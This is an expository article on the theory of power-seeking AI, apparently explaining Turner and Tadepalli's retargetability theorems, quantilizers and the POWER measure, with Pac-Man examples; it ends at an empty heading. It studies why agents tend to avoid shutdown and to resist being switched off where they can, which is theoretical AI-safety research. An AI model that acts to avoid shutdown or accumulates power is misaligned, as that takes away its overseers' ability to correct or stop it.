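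For example, suppose the Pac-Man utilities are (5, 5, 5) with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 are one of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, all equally likely. Permutations leave this distribution unchanged. A fruit is best and the ghost is not with probability 0.067, twice the 0.033 probability of the reverse. But some fruit is among the best outcomes with probability 0.967, almost the same as the ghost's 0.933.

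### A cycle of majorities

The symbol ≥ suggests an ordering: if B beats A and C beats B, then C should beat A. The "most" relation does not work that way. Suppose an agent chooses among three lotteries over ghost, cherry and apple:

- X = (1/6, 2/6, 3/6)
- Y = (3/6, 1/6, 2/6)
- Z = (2/6, 3/6, 1/6)

The agent's utility function gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two, so there are three possible utility functions, and they form one orbit. The agent chooses each lottery with probability proportional to that lottery's expected utility. If the ghost is the outcome with utility 1, the lotteries' expected utilities are their chances of reaching the ghost: 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. These add up to 1, so they are also the choice probabilities. The table gives all the choice probabilities in sixths.

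| | Cares about ghost | Cares about cherry | Cares about apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chooses Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chooses Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X is more probable than Y in the second and third columns, Y is more probable than Z in the first and third, and Z is more probable than X in the first and second. So X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two columns to one, a factor of 2.

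Retargetability follows the same cycle. The agent favours Y over X only when it cares about the ghost. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives one of the other two parameters, and the agent favours X under both. The agent is therefore 2-fold retargetable from Y to X, and by the same reasoning from Z to Y and from X to Z. The theorem applies to each pair, and its conclusion holds for all three.

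The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern in elections in the eighteenth century. Here, the three utility functions are the voters. The first ranks the lotteries Y, Z, X, the second ranks them Z, X, Y, and the third ranks them X, Y, Z. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Counting which parameters favour which option is a majority vote, so it can produce the same cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox.

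A cycle arises because a different set of parameters makes up each majority. The agent that cares about the apple is the only one for which X beats Y and Y beats Z. Turner and colleagues warn of a related problem with their ranking of states by power. They prove that each inequality in the ranking holds for most distributions over reward functions, but different distributions may satisfy different inequalities, so the whole ranking may not hold for most distributions.

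Turner and Tadepalli prove only what they call limited transitivity. If most parameters favour B over A, the relation survives when we replace p(B | θ) with something at least as large at every parameter, or p(A | θ) with something at least as small. For example, if B is the option set {cherry, apple}, we can add an orange to it as long as this never makes the agent less likely to end at a fruit in the set. The relation may not survive if we replace B with an option that beats it at most parameters but not all. The theorem's pairwise comparisons therefore cannot be chained into a ranking of many options.

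### Adding up instead of counting

*Natural Abstraction* drops the "most" relation because that relation can be circular. The post compares schemes for deciding what information an agent should keep about its surroundings when it can keep only a limited amount. It first ranks one scheme above another if the first is worth more under most utility functions. But it also gives three schemes where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, which a computer check confirmed.

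Adding up the values over each orbit fixes this. With a factor of 1, B beats A if the sum of p(B | θ′) over each orbit is at least the sum of p(A | θ′). Each option then has one total per orbit, and comparing totals cannot produce a cycle. In the example with three lotteries, every row adds up to six sixths, so X, Y and Z draw. The sum also accounts for margins. For the agent with the biased coin, the ghost's total is 3.96 and the fruit's is 2.04, so the ghost wins by sum although the fruit wins by count.

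Ties complicate factors above 1. If a procedure returns 1 for both A and B at some parameters, as in the version of the maximiser that only reports whether a set contains a best outcome, those parameters add equally to both totals and bring the ratio closer to 1. We can avoid this by leaving out the parameters at which A and B tie. But the parameters left out then depend on which pair we compare, so the relation is no longer obviously transitive. *Natural Abstraction* states that it is transitive, and a short calculation confirms this.

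Let S_A be the total for A over an orbit, and let T_AB be the part of that total that comes from parameters at which A and B tie. B beats A by a factor of *n* if S_B − T_AB ≥ *n*(S_A − T_AB), and C beats B if the same holds with the letters moved along. Rearranged, the two assumptions are

S_B ≥ *n*S_A − (*n* − 1)T_AB and S_C ≥ S_B + (*n* − 1)(S_B − T_BC).

Putting the first into the second gives

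S_C ≥ *n*S_A − (*n* − 1)(T_AB + T_BC − S_B).

The last bracket is at most T_AC. A parameter at which all three options tie adds the same amount to the bracket as to T_AC. If B ties with only one of the others, the parameter adds nothing to the bracket. If B ties with neither, the parameter either subtracts from the bracket or leaves it unchanged. So S_C ≥ *n*S_A − (*n* − 1)T_AC, which means that C beats A by a factor of *n*.

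The calculation also shows that the original "most" relation is transitive for procedures that return only 0 or 1, as *Natural Abstraction* points out in a footnote. Wherever A and B differ, one of them has the value 1 and the other 0, so adding up the values is the same as counting the wins, and the two relations coincide. Statements about which option sets contain an optimal outcome are of this type. The cycle above needed intermediate probabilities. An agent that always took the lottery with the highest expected utility would choose Y, Z and X in the three columns, so each pair would draw with one win apiece.

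Ordinary retargetability does not guarantee that B's total is at least as large as A's, as the biased coin shows. The guarantee holds if there is one permutation φ such that, whenever p(A | θ) exceeds p(B | θ) by some amount *c*, p(B | φ·θ) exceeds p(A | φ·θ) by at least *c*. Every parameter that favours A then has a partner that favours B by at least as much, and no two share a partner, so the leads for A cannot add up to more than the leads for B. The maximiser meets this condition because its margin is 1 before and after a swap. The agent with the biased coin does not, because a margin of 1 for the ghost becomes a margin of 0.02 for fruit.

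*Natural Abstraction* reaches the same conclusion from equivariance, which means that relabelling the options and the parameter together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If a Pac-Man agent is equivariant, its chance of choosing the ghost under some utility function equals its chance of choosing the cherry after we swap the utilities of ghost and cherry. As the utility function runs through its six arrangements, the swapped version runs through the same six in a different order. The ghost and the cherry therefore have the same total probability over the orbit, and so does the apple. An equivariant agent that always ends at one of the three outcomes must choose a fruit two thirds of the time on average over the orbit, however noisy its choices are. This result doesn't apply to the agent with the biased coin, because that agent treats the ghost differently from the fruits.

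### Allowing fewer permutations

So far an orbit has contained every rearrangement of a parameter. Requiring a distribution to give all of them equal probability is a strong assumption, and often only part of it is acceptable. For example, we might have no idea whether an agent values the ghost or the cherry more, but be fairly sure that it dislikes apples. *Natural Abstraction* therefore allows any group of permutations, which is a collection that contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying one member after another. This makes the orbits smaller, and the distribution has to give equal probability only to parameters in the same orbit.

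For the maximiser with utilities 10, 5 and 0, different groups give different results:

| Permutations allowed | Sizes of the orbits | Parameters for fruit and ghost in each orbit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 6 | 4 and 2 | 2 |
| the three rotations | 3, 3 | 2 and 1; 2 and 1 | 2 |
| leave in place, or swap ghost and cherry | 2, 2, 2 | 1 and 1; 1 and 1; 2 and 0 | 1 |
| leave in place | six orbits of 1 | 1 and 0 in four; 0 and 1 in two | none |

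A rotation moves every value the same number of places along, including zero places. The three rotations already give the full factor of 2, so the two-thirds result only requires a distribution that rotations leave unchanged. With only the swap of ghost and cherry, the factor falls to 1, but we need only the weaker assumption that exchanging the values of ghost and cherry makes no difference to their probability. An agent that always gives the apple 0, and is equally likely to give the ghost 10 and the cherry 5 or the other way round, satisfies this assumption and chooses the ghost exactly half the time. If the only permitted permutation is the one that moves nothing, each parameter is its own orbit, and the relation holds only if no parameter favours A.

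The choice of group determines how much one has to assume. The last row requires agreement among all parameters but assumes nothing about how likely they are. The first row allows parameters that favour A, but requires every rearrangement of the utilities to be equally likely.

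## Which decision rules are retargetable

Checking the definition of retargetability directly means finding *n* permutations and testing them on every orbit, which is practical only for toy examples. Turner and Tadepalli proved that for a large family of decision rules, those that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, it is enough to compare the option sets A and B. The family includes maximisers, agents that pick the worst option, and agents that accept anything good enough.

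### Copies of an option set

An option here is an outcome lottery that the agent can bring about, and C is the set of all its options. The theorem requires more of B than a greater number of options: B has to contain copies of A. A set copy is a subset of B that becomes A when an involution relabels the outcomes. B contains *n* copies of A if there are involutions φ₁, …, φₙ such that

- φᵢ·A is a subset of B for every *i* (call this subset Bᵢ), and
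- φᵢ·Bⱼ = Bⱼ whenever *i* and *j* differ, so each involution leaves the other copies as they were.

In the Pac-Man maze, let A = {ghost}. Swapping ghost and cherry turns A into {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged, while swapping ghost and apple turns A into {apple} and leaves {cherry} unchanged. So {cherry, apple} contains two copies of A.

If A has several options, each copy must reproduce all of them. If the maze has two ghosts in A and four fruits in B, we can pair the ghosts with the first two fruits for one copy and with the last two for another. With three fruits, there is only one copy, and the third fruit is left over. Leftover options in B don't stop the theorem from applying, but they don't raise the factor it guarantees. Here that factor is 1, although a maximiser with five different utilities chooses a fruit in 72 of the 120 arrangements and a ghost in 48, a factor of 1.5.

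### Two sufficient conditions

Suppose B contains *n* copies of A and the parameter can be any utility function **u**. Two conditions on the rule then guarantee *n*-fold retargetability:

1. Relabelling the options and the utility function together never lowers the choice probability: p(X | **u**) ≤ p(φᵢ·X | φᵢ·**u**).
2. A set of options is never less likely to be chosen than one of its subsets.

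To see why, take a utility function **u** that favours A and apply φᵢ to it. The conditions give

p(A | φᵢ·**u**) ≤ p(Bᵢ | **u**) ≤ p(B | **u**) < p(A | **u**) ≤ p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·**u**) ≤ p(B | φᵢ·**u**).

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that **u** favours A. Every step between A and Bᵢ uses condition 1, because φᵢ turns A into Bᵢ and φᵢ·**u** back into **u**. Every step from Bᵢ to B uses condition 2. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that the rule favours B at φᵢ·**u**, so φᵢ has redirected it.

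Different involutions must also give different results. Suppose instead that φᵢ·**u** = φⱼ·**v**, where **u** and **v** both favour A and *i* and *j* differ. Then

p(A | **v**) ≤ p(Bⱼ | φⱼ·**v**) = p(Bⱼ | φᵢ·**u**) ≤ p(Bⱼ | **u**) ≤ p(B | **u**) < p(A | **u**).

The step from φᵢ·**u** back to **u** works because φᵢ leaves Bⱼ unchanged. So A is less probable at **v** than at **u**. But swapping **u** and **v** in the same argument shows that A is less probable at **u** than at **v**, which is a contradiction.

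If condition 1 holds for every set X, the inequality is an equality, because an involution undoes itself and applying the condition twice bounds each probability by the other. The proof uses condition 1 only for passing from A to a copy and for copies that φᵢ leaves unchanged, so a rule may be biased towards B. For example, suppose an agent maximises utility three quarters of the time and otherwise takes a random fruit. When the ghost is best, the agent takes it with probability 3/4. After we swap ghost and cherry, it takes the cherry with probability 7/8. The inequality holds in the direction the proof needs, and the agent is 2-fold retargetable.

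### Rules that depend only on expected utility

A rule is EU-determined if p(X | **u**) depends only on the expected utilities of the options in X and in C, and on how many options each set contains. An agent could follow such a rule knowing only the list of expected utilities, and not which option each one belongs to. The rule therefore gives a ghost worth 10 the same probability as a cherry worth 10.

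Such rules meet both conditions. Relabelling outcomes the same way in a lottery and in the utility function leaves the expected utility unchanged, so the agent receives the same list of expected utilities. The rule is therefore equivariant, which means it satisfies condition 1 with equality. Condition 2 holds for any function that returns the probability of choosing something from a set, since adding options to the set cannot reduce that probability.

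The result is Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13. Suppose B contains *n* copies of A under involutions φᵢ that also leave C unchanged (φᵢ·C = C). Then, for every EU-determined rule that returns the probability of choosing from a set, most utility functions favour B over A by a factor of *n*.

The requirement about C matters when some options belong to neither A nor B. For example, suppose there are four outcomes: ghost, cherry, apple and an empty corridor. The only option in A is a coin toss between ghost and corridor. B contains two coin tosses, one between cherry and corridor and one between apple and corridor, so it contains two copies of A. The agent can also have the cherry or the apple for certain, and these two options are in neither set. The utilities 10, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. A maximiser chooses from A in eight cases, from B in four, and one of the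 certain fruits in the other twelve. It chooses from A more often than from B, even though B contains two copies of A, because whenever a fruit is worth 10, the agent takes that fruit for certain instead of choosing a coin toss from B. When the ghost is worth 10, the agent chooses from A because it cannot have the ghost for certain. Swapping ghost and cherry would turn the certain cherry into a certain ghost, which C does not contain, so the theorem does not apply.

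The theorem covers a wide range of agents that meet its conditions, including one that tosses a coin to decide which of two EU-determined rules to follow and one that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to a randomly generated number. It also covers planners that overlook many of their options. Turner models such a planner by restricting C to the plans it knows how to carry out. The theorem then applies if the part of B that the planner knows contains copies of the part of A that it knows, and the involutions leave the smaller C unchanged.

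### The rules in the Pac-Man maze

Turner and Tadepalli work through the following rules in their Proposition A.11:

- **Maximising** picks an option with the highest expected utility.
- **Minimising** picks one with the lowest, which amounts to maximising −**u**.
- **Boltzmann choice** picks each option with probability proportional to e^(EU/T), where EU is the option's expected utility and T is a positive number called the temperature. It is close to maximising at low temperatures and close to a random choice at high ones.
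- **Best of *k*** draws *k* options uniformly at random, possibly with repeats, and takes the best of them.
- **Satisficing** picks at random among the options with expected utility of at least *t*.
- **Quantilizing** ranks the options by expected utility and samples from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution. In the proposition, the base distribution gives every option the same probability.

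The table below applies these rules, and the agent that aims for a random number (here between 0 and 10), to the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. The probability of ending at a fruit depends only on the ghost's utility, which takes each value in two arrangements. The last column counts the arrangements that favour fruit, tie, and favour the ghost, in that order.

| Rule | P(fruit), ghost has 10 | P(fruit), ghost has 5 | P(fruit), ghost has 0 | Fruit, tie, ghost |
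|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Minimising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 20 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Best of 2 | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8/9 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Satisficing, t = 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2, 4, 0 |
| Quantilizing, q = 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Closest to a random number | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 4, 2, 0 |

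For Boltzmann choice at T = 1, the three outcomes have weights e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e⁰ = 1, so the best outcome gets 99.3 per cent of the total. At T = 20, the weights are about 1.65, 1.28 and 1. The ghost gets only 42 per cent even when it is worth 10, so no arrangement favours it.

Two draws give nine equally likely pairs. The agent chooses the best outcome in five of them, the middle one in three, and the worst in one, where it draws the worst outcome twice. The quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 samples from the top half of the base distribution. The best outcome makes up a third of the whole distribution and so two thirds of that half, and the middle outcome makes up the rest.

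The average probability of fruit in each row is exactly two thirds, as it must be for any equivariant agent that always ends at one of the three outcomes.

### Counting the satisficer's choices

Of the proposition's rules in the table, only the satisficer with a threshold of 3 produces ties. Four of its six cases are ties and B wins strictly in the other two, so the figure of two thirds in Turner and Tadepalli's caption is wrong for this rule.

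The theorem still holds, because ties do not count and B's two wins are at least twice A's zero wins. In the orbit of (10, 2, 0), only the outcome worth 10 reaches the threshold, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. Fruit wins four times and the ghost twice.

Changing the threshold has a similar effect on the original orbit:

| Threshold *t* | Acceptable outcomes | Fruit, tie, ghost |
|---|---|---|
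| 0 or less | all three | 6, 0, 0 |
| above 0, up to 5 | the best two | 2, 4, 0 |
| above 5, up to 10 | the best one | 4, 0, 2 |
| above 10 | none | 0, 6, 0 |

(If no outcome is acceptable, the formula returns 0 for every set, so A and B tie.)

The agent that accepts anything favours fruit in every arrangement, while the most demanding agent that still finds something acceptable favours the ghost in two of them. The tendency towards B therefore remains when the agent is less demanding. Turner concludes that agents based on expected utility are difficult to get right because it is so easy to turn them towards a different outcome, not because they maximise too hard.

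### Why having more options is not enough

Turner gives a small example in which B has twice as many options as A but contains no copy of it. A consists of outcome 1 for certain, and B consists of two gambles on the other outcomes:

A = {(1, 0, 0)} and B = {(0, 0.3, 0.7), (0, 0.7, 0.3)}.

A permutation only rearranges the probabilities in a lottery, so it can turn (1, 0, 0) into another certain outcome but never into a gamble. Suppose a maximiser faces this choice with the utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order. Each row of the table covers two of the six permutations.

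| Utility of outcome 1 | Value of A | Best value in B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | A |
| 9 | 9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | B |

The maximiser picks A in four of the six permutations. Adding to B a thousand more gambles with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 would make no difference, because none of them is ever better than both of the original two.

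With utilities 10, 5 and 0, the result is the opposite. When outcome 1 is worth 5, the better gamble is worth 7, so B wins four to two. The result switches when the middle utility is 7. The relation "most parameters favour B" has to hold in every orbit, so the orbits with a middle utility above 7 are enough to break it. But B is still the likelier choice overall if we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly from the same range. Outcome 1 is then the best a third of the time. In the third of cases where it is the middle one, it beats the gambles 30 per cent of the time. The maximiser therefore chooses A with probability 0.43 and B with probability 0.57.

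Nearly certain gambles are almost copies. If B contains (0, 0.99, 0.01) and (0, 0.01, 0.99), the probability of A under the same random draw is 0.337, barely above the one third it would be if B contained two true copies. The theorem still fails, because in some orbits the middle utility is very close to the highest. Turner expects a tendency to stay alive to survive small irregularities like this, and regards the version that holds in every orbit as a particularly strong form of instrumental convergence.

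### Rules with a preference of their own

A rule can avoid Theorem A.13 only by using something other than expected utility. A simple way is to give A priority. Suppose the satisficer with a threshold of 3 always takes the ghost when it is acceptable, and otherwise takes a fruit. The ghost reaches the threshold in four of the six arrangements, so the agent takes the ghost in four and a fruit in two. The agent still responds to its utility function, but it is no longer retargetable from A to B. If A stood for shutting down, the agent would shut down whenever doing so was good enough.

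A bonus for A works less reliably, because its effect depends on the scale of the utilities. If a maximiser adds 6 to the ghost's utility, a ghost worth 5 counts as 11 and beats a fruit worth 10, so the ghost wins in four of the six arrangements. With a bonus of 4, the ghost wins in only two, the same as with no bonus. But in the orbit of (1, 0.5, 0), a bonus of 4 makes the ghost win every time. The agent is therefore not retargetable on the set of all utility functions, although the bonus has little effect in orbits with large differences in utility.

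Imitation is Turner's main example of a decision rule that is not retargetable. A system trained to copy human behaviour does what the demonstrators did, so if they rarely seized power, the system is biased against doing so. Its choice doesn't depend on a utility function, so changing the utility function cannot redirect it. A perfect copy of a player who usually goes to the ghost favours A under every utility function, as the stubborn procedure does. However, if we count the set of demonstrations as the parameter, new demonstrations can change what the system does. The result also depends on the demonstrators, since a perfect copy of a player who usually goes for fruit never favours A and is therefore vacuously retargetable.

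Choosing actions at random also fails to produce a tendency to survive, although choosing outcomes at random does produce one. If Pac-Man picks one of the many possible endings at random and then steers towards it, he nearly always has to survive the first move. If he picks each move at random, a ghost will probably catch him early, whatever his utility function. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

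### Quantilizers with a biased base

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers, whose utility functions may leave out things their operators care about (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). In Taylor's example, a maximiser told to make money on the stock market doesn't take into account whether it accidentally causes a crash.

Quantilization depends on the choice of base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) used human demonstrations as the base. With *q* = 0.1, the agent samples from the best tenth of what people did, as ranked by the stated utility function. With *q* = 1 it imitates them, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks the best action that any of them might have taken. Proposition A.11 covers only a uniform base, and a base that favours A can change the result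 completely.

Suppose the demonstrators went to the ghost 80 per cent of the time and to each fruit 10 per cent of the time. With utilities still at 10, 5 and 0, the probability of fruit is as follows.

| *q* | Ghost has 10 | Ghost has 5 | Ghost has 0 | Favour fruit | Favour ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |
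| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If *q* = 0.5 and the ghost is worth 5, the better fruit, with a base probability of 0.1, fills a fifth of the top half, and the ghost fills the rest. A quantilizer's probability of choosing an action is never more than 1/*q* times that action's base probability. The two fruits together have a base probability of 0.2, so their combined probability is at most 0.2/*q*. For any *q* above 0.4, this is less than one half, so the quantilizer favours the ghost whatever the utilities are. At *q* = 0.1, the bound has no effect, and the quantilizer makes the same choices as a maximiser.

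Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency towards B persists with an uneven base as long as every option in B has at least as high a base probability as every option in A. We can check this for Pac-Man. The quantilizer favours the ghost only if it gives the ghost a probability above one half, which requires the ghost's base probability to be more than *q*/2. Each fruit has at least as high a base probability, so a fruit ranked above the ghost would get more than half, leaving the ghost less than half. The ghost must therefore rank first. Swapping its utility with a fruit's puts that fruit first, so the fruit gets more than half.

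In an addendum to the post on satisficers, Turner argues that a base distribution that looks safe may still be a poor choice. Most plans sampled from it may be useless, and users would probably keep sampling until they got a useful one. The relevant probability is then that a plan is safe given that it is useful. Suppose that out of 1,000 plans from the base, 980 achieve nothing, 5 are useful and safe, and 15 are useful but involve seizing power. Only 1.5 per cent of all plans are dangerous, but users who discard the useless ones will end up with a dangerous plan 75 per cent of the time.

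### What a less retargetable rule costs

Turner concludes that if a decision rule flexible enough to act on any goal we can express leads to power-seeking under most goals, it may be safer to build an AI system with a less flexible rule that is biased towards reasonable behaviour, as an imitator is. This would mean giving up a system that we can direct towards any such goal, which seems a natural thing to want. Turner and Tadepalli likewise list non-retargetable decision-making among the cases in which their results give no cause for concern.

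Retargetability is also much of what makes a system useful. Turner notes that easily retargetable processes will often have more economic value because they can serve many purposes. Imitation is limited by what the demonstrator can do, so it can be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if its demonstrator can't do one. Turner describes a tension between wanting AI to carry out some drastic act that would end the period of danger from AI and wanting a procedure that is not too sensitive to mistakes in its parameters.

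Carey examined a version of this trade-off for quantilizers. In that model, an action's true value is the stated reward plus a hidden reward that the designers left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and lowers the value of the demonstrators' actions by *k* on average. It then lowers the value of a quantilizer's actions by at most *k*/*q* on average. If *k* is 1, this loss is at most 10 when *q* = 0.1 and at most 100 when *q* = 0.01. Lowering *q* therefore raises the stated reward but weakens the guarantee. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

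Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that an agent could exploit. In one, a hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, though the aim was for it to hop along without falling. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly by the true measure. The quantilizers did better than these agents. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball.

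## From more options to more power

The theorem about retargetable procedures concerns which of two option sets a procedure tends to choose from, and it applies whether or not the choice has anything to do with power. Turner and Tadepalli get from there to the title of their paper with a short argument about Pac-Man:

1. The procedure is retargetable from A = {ghost} to B = {cherry, apple}.
2. Under most parameter settings, it therefore chooses an outcome in B.
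3. Pac-Man can reach the outcomes in B only by staying alive, which keeps his options open.
4. Moving to a state that keeps options open is seeking power.
5. So under most parameter settings, the procedure seeks power.

The theorem covers only the step from retargetability to choosing from B. Pac-Man must survive to reach the fruit in this maze, but we would have to check whether the same is true in any other environment. Treating open options as power is an interpretation, which Turner and Tadepalli introduce with the word "intuitively".

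The larger set can also be the one without power. Suppose a maze has one cherry and three ghosts, and each ghost leads to a different final screen. A utility maximiser is 3-fold retargetable from {cherry} to the set of three ghosts. If the four outcomes have different utilities, it dies in three quarters of the ways to assign those utilities to the outcomes.

For trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli define seeking power more exactly, as moving to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. They add that such states generally give access to larger option sets. The argument from more options to more power requires the converse, that the larger option set is reached through such states. Checking this requires a measure of power.

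### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and call their measure POWER. For a state *s*, a discount rate γ and a probability distribution D over reward functions, it is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

- V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from *s* when the reward function is R.
- R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and has no control over it.
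- E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step. The later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Without this factor, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At the ghost, Pac-Man can only stay where he is, so his average reward per step is the ghost's reward. That reward averages 1/2 over the draws, so the state's POWER is 1/2. At a junction that leads to the cherry and the apple, he can choose the one with the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the junction's POWER is 2/3. With a third fruit, it would be 3/4.

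POWER also reflects how long an agent can stay in the states it prefers. For example, suppose an agent can either stay in its current state or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must come straight back. It has two states to choose from, but it can occupy the neighbour only every other step. POWER at the current state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

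The result depends on D. If D assigns probability 1 to the ghost being worth 1 and everything else 0, the ghost has a POWER of 1 and the junction has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states by counting over the orbit of D, the same way they compare choices. Of the three distributions that put all the reward on a single ending, one gives the ghost more POWER and two give the junction more.

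POWER also assumes that the agent plays perfectly. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment in which one state leads easily to two endings. A second state has an astronomical number of actions, nearly all of which lead to the same ending, while two particular actions lead to two others. With uniform rewards, the second state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but an agent that will never find those two actions can expect a reward of only 1/2 there. Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER based on the policies an agent can actually find.

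### The 2021 theorem

Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, the action that leads to more POWER also tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and that the possible futures after going right contain a copy of those after going left. A copy here is a set copy, with each future represented by the discounted time that it spends in each state. Two results then hold at every discount rate:

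- Going right leads to at least as much POWER under most distributions over reward functions, provided that the agent cannot return to the fork after going left.
- Going right is at least as likely to be optimal under most distributions, provided that no third action at the fork leads to the same states.

If going right offers an additional future that is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse statements are false, so the two directions are not tied.

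In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who needs to go shopping and phones a friend. The caller can ask for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. Asking politely leaves open everything the caller could do after the insult and adds the chance of a lift. Turner called the condition delicate because one set of futures has to match part of the other exactly.

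The requirement is easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time. This average depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state, and not on what happens on the way there. For example, the agent might stay at the cherry forever or alternate between two rooms. Suppose a set of reachable patterns D contains a copy of another set D′, and the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be the single best one. Then most reward functions favour ending up in D over D′.

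Such agents therefore tend not to stay forever in any particular state if they could stay in another instead. A robot will tend not to idle forever at the exact centre of a room, but it may well cross the centre on its way elsewhere. But an agent that enters a terminal state has to stay there, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown altogether in environments where shutdown is a terminal state and they have other places to stay.

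When two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek more POWER. For optimal agents, this proves a formal version of the title argument. The general theorem shows only that satisficers and other rules that fall short of optimal tend to choose from B. We need the separate result about POWER to conclude that they tend to move to a state with more POWER.

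### From one half to three quarters

The 2021 results guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favours the larger set or is indifferent. Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem D.11 strengthens this for agents that maximise average reward: if D contains *n* copies of D′, and the condition about shared states holds, most reward functions favour D by a factor of *n*. Their Corollary D.12 applies this to states where the agent can stay forever. If a set contains *k* of these states, and at least *n* × *k* others lie outside it, the agent tends to end up outside the set by a factor of *n*.

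They apply it to a small environment from the 2021 paper. The start has three exits:

- One leads to a dead end.
- One leads to a pair of states where the agent can stay in the first or alternate between the two.
- One leads to a pair of states where it can stay in either.

The agent can stay in three states besides the dead end, so *k* is 1 and *n* is 3. For every reward function, avoiding the dead end is optimal in at least three quarters of the orbit. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only half.

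Three quarters is a lower limit. If we draw the rewards independently and uniformly, the dead end is best with probability 0.235, slightly less than a quarter. Alternating between two states sometimes beats the dead end when staying in any single state would not. The corollary's count excludes these cases.

The factor can be very large in richer environments. With 999,999 other states to stay in, immediate death would be the only best choice in at most one millionth of each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that the fraction for Pac-Man may be about that small. A lemma in the same appendix gives a factor of *n* when comparing the average value of the best available option, and hence when comparing POWER between states.

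### When seeking power is a detour

An action that leads to more POWER is not always the one that most goals favour. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a traveller who can teleport to every place on Earth except one, but could spend an extra step on an upgrade that adds it. The upgrade increases the traveller's power, but most destinations don't require it, so for most goals it wastes time.

Suppose a short road leads to a junction with two final destinations, and a slightly longer road leads to a hub with access to those two plus a third one. The agent earns no reward on the way, and we draw each destination's reward uniformly between 0 and 1. For a very patient agent, the hub has a POWER of 3/4 and the junction has 2/3. But the longer road is worth taking only if the third destination is the best, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues built an environment with the same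 three figures to prove that more POWER does not imply a higher probability of being optimal.

The two measures disagree because POWER is an average and the probability of being optimal is a count. The longer road is much better in a third of the cases and very slightly worse in the rest, so its average is higher even though it is worse in most cases. The 2021 theorem excludes this case because it requires a fork whose branches lead to separate places, and here both roads lead to the same two destinations.

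### Power over people

Neither POWER nor the size of B measures power over others. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, and each would give way if anyone suggested something different. Each can therefore bring about any order, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another, because each can then secure its preferred outcome only if the others cannot prevent it.

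Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from switching them off "if physically possible", which depends on the environment. If no available action blocks the off switch, the theorems give no reason to expect resistance, because the agent can't choose a future in which it survives.

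It also matters what the agent wants power for. Turner and Tadepalli want a robotic cartographer that serves human interests to prevent itself from being deactivated. Turner told AXRP that power-seeking is not intrinsically bad, but expected most of the ways in which it could happen to be catastrophic, because relatively few goals would lead an agent to use its power for people's benefit. (The theorems do not establish this, and Thorstad argues that they fail to support even the form of instrumental convergence that arguments about existential risk need.)

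### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

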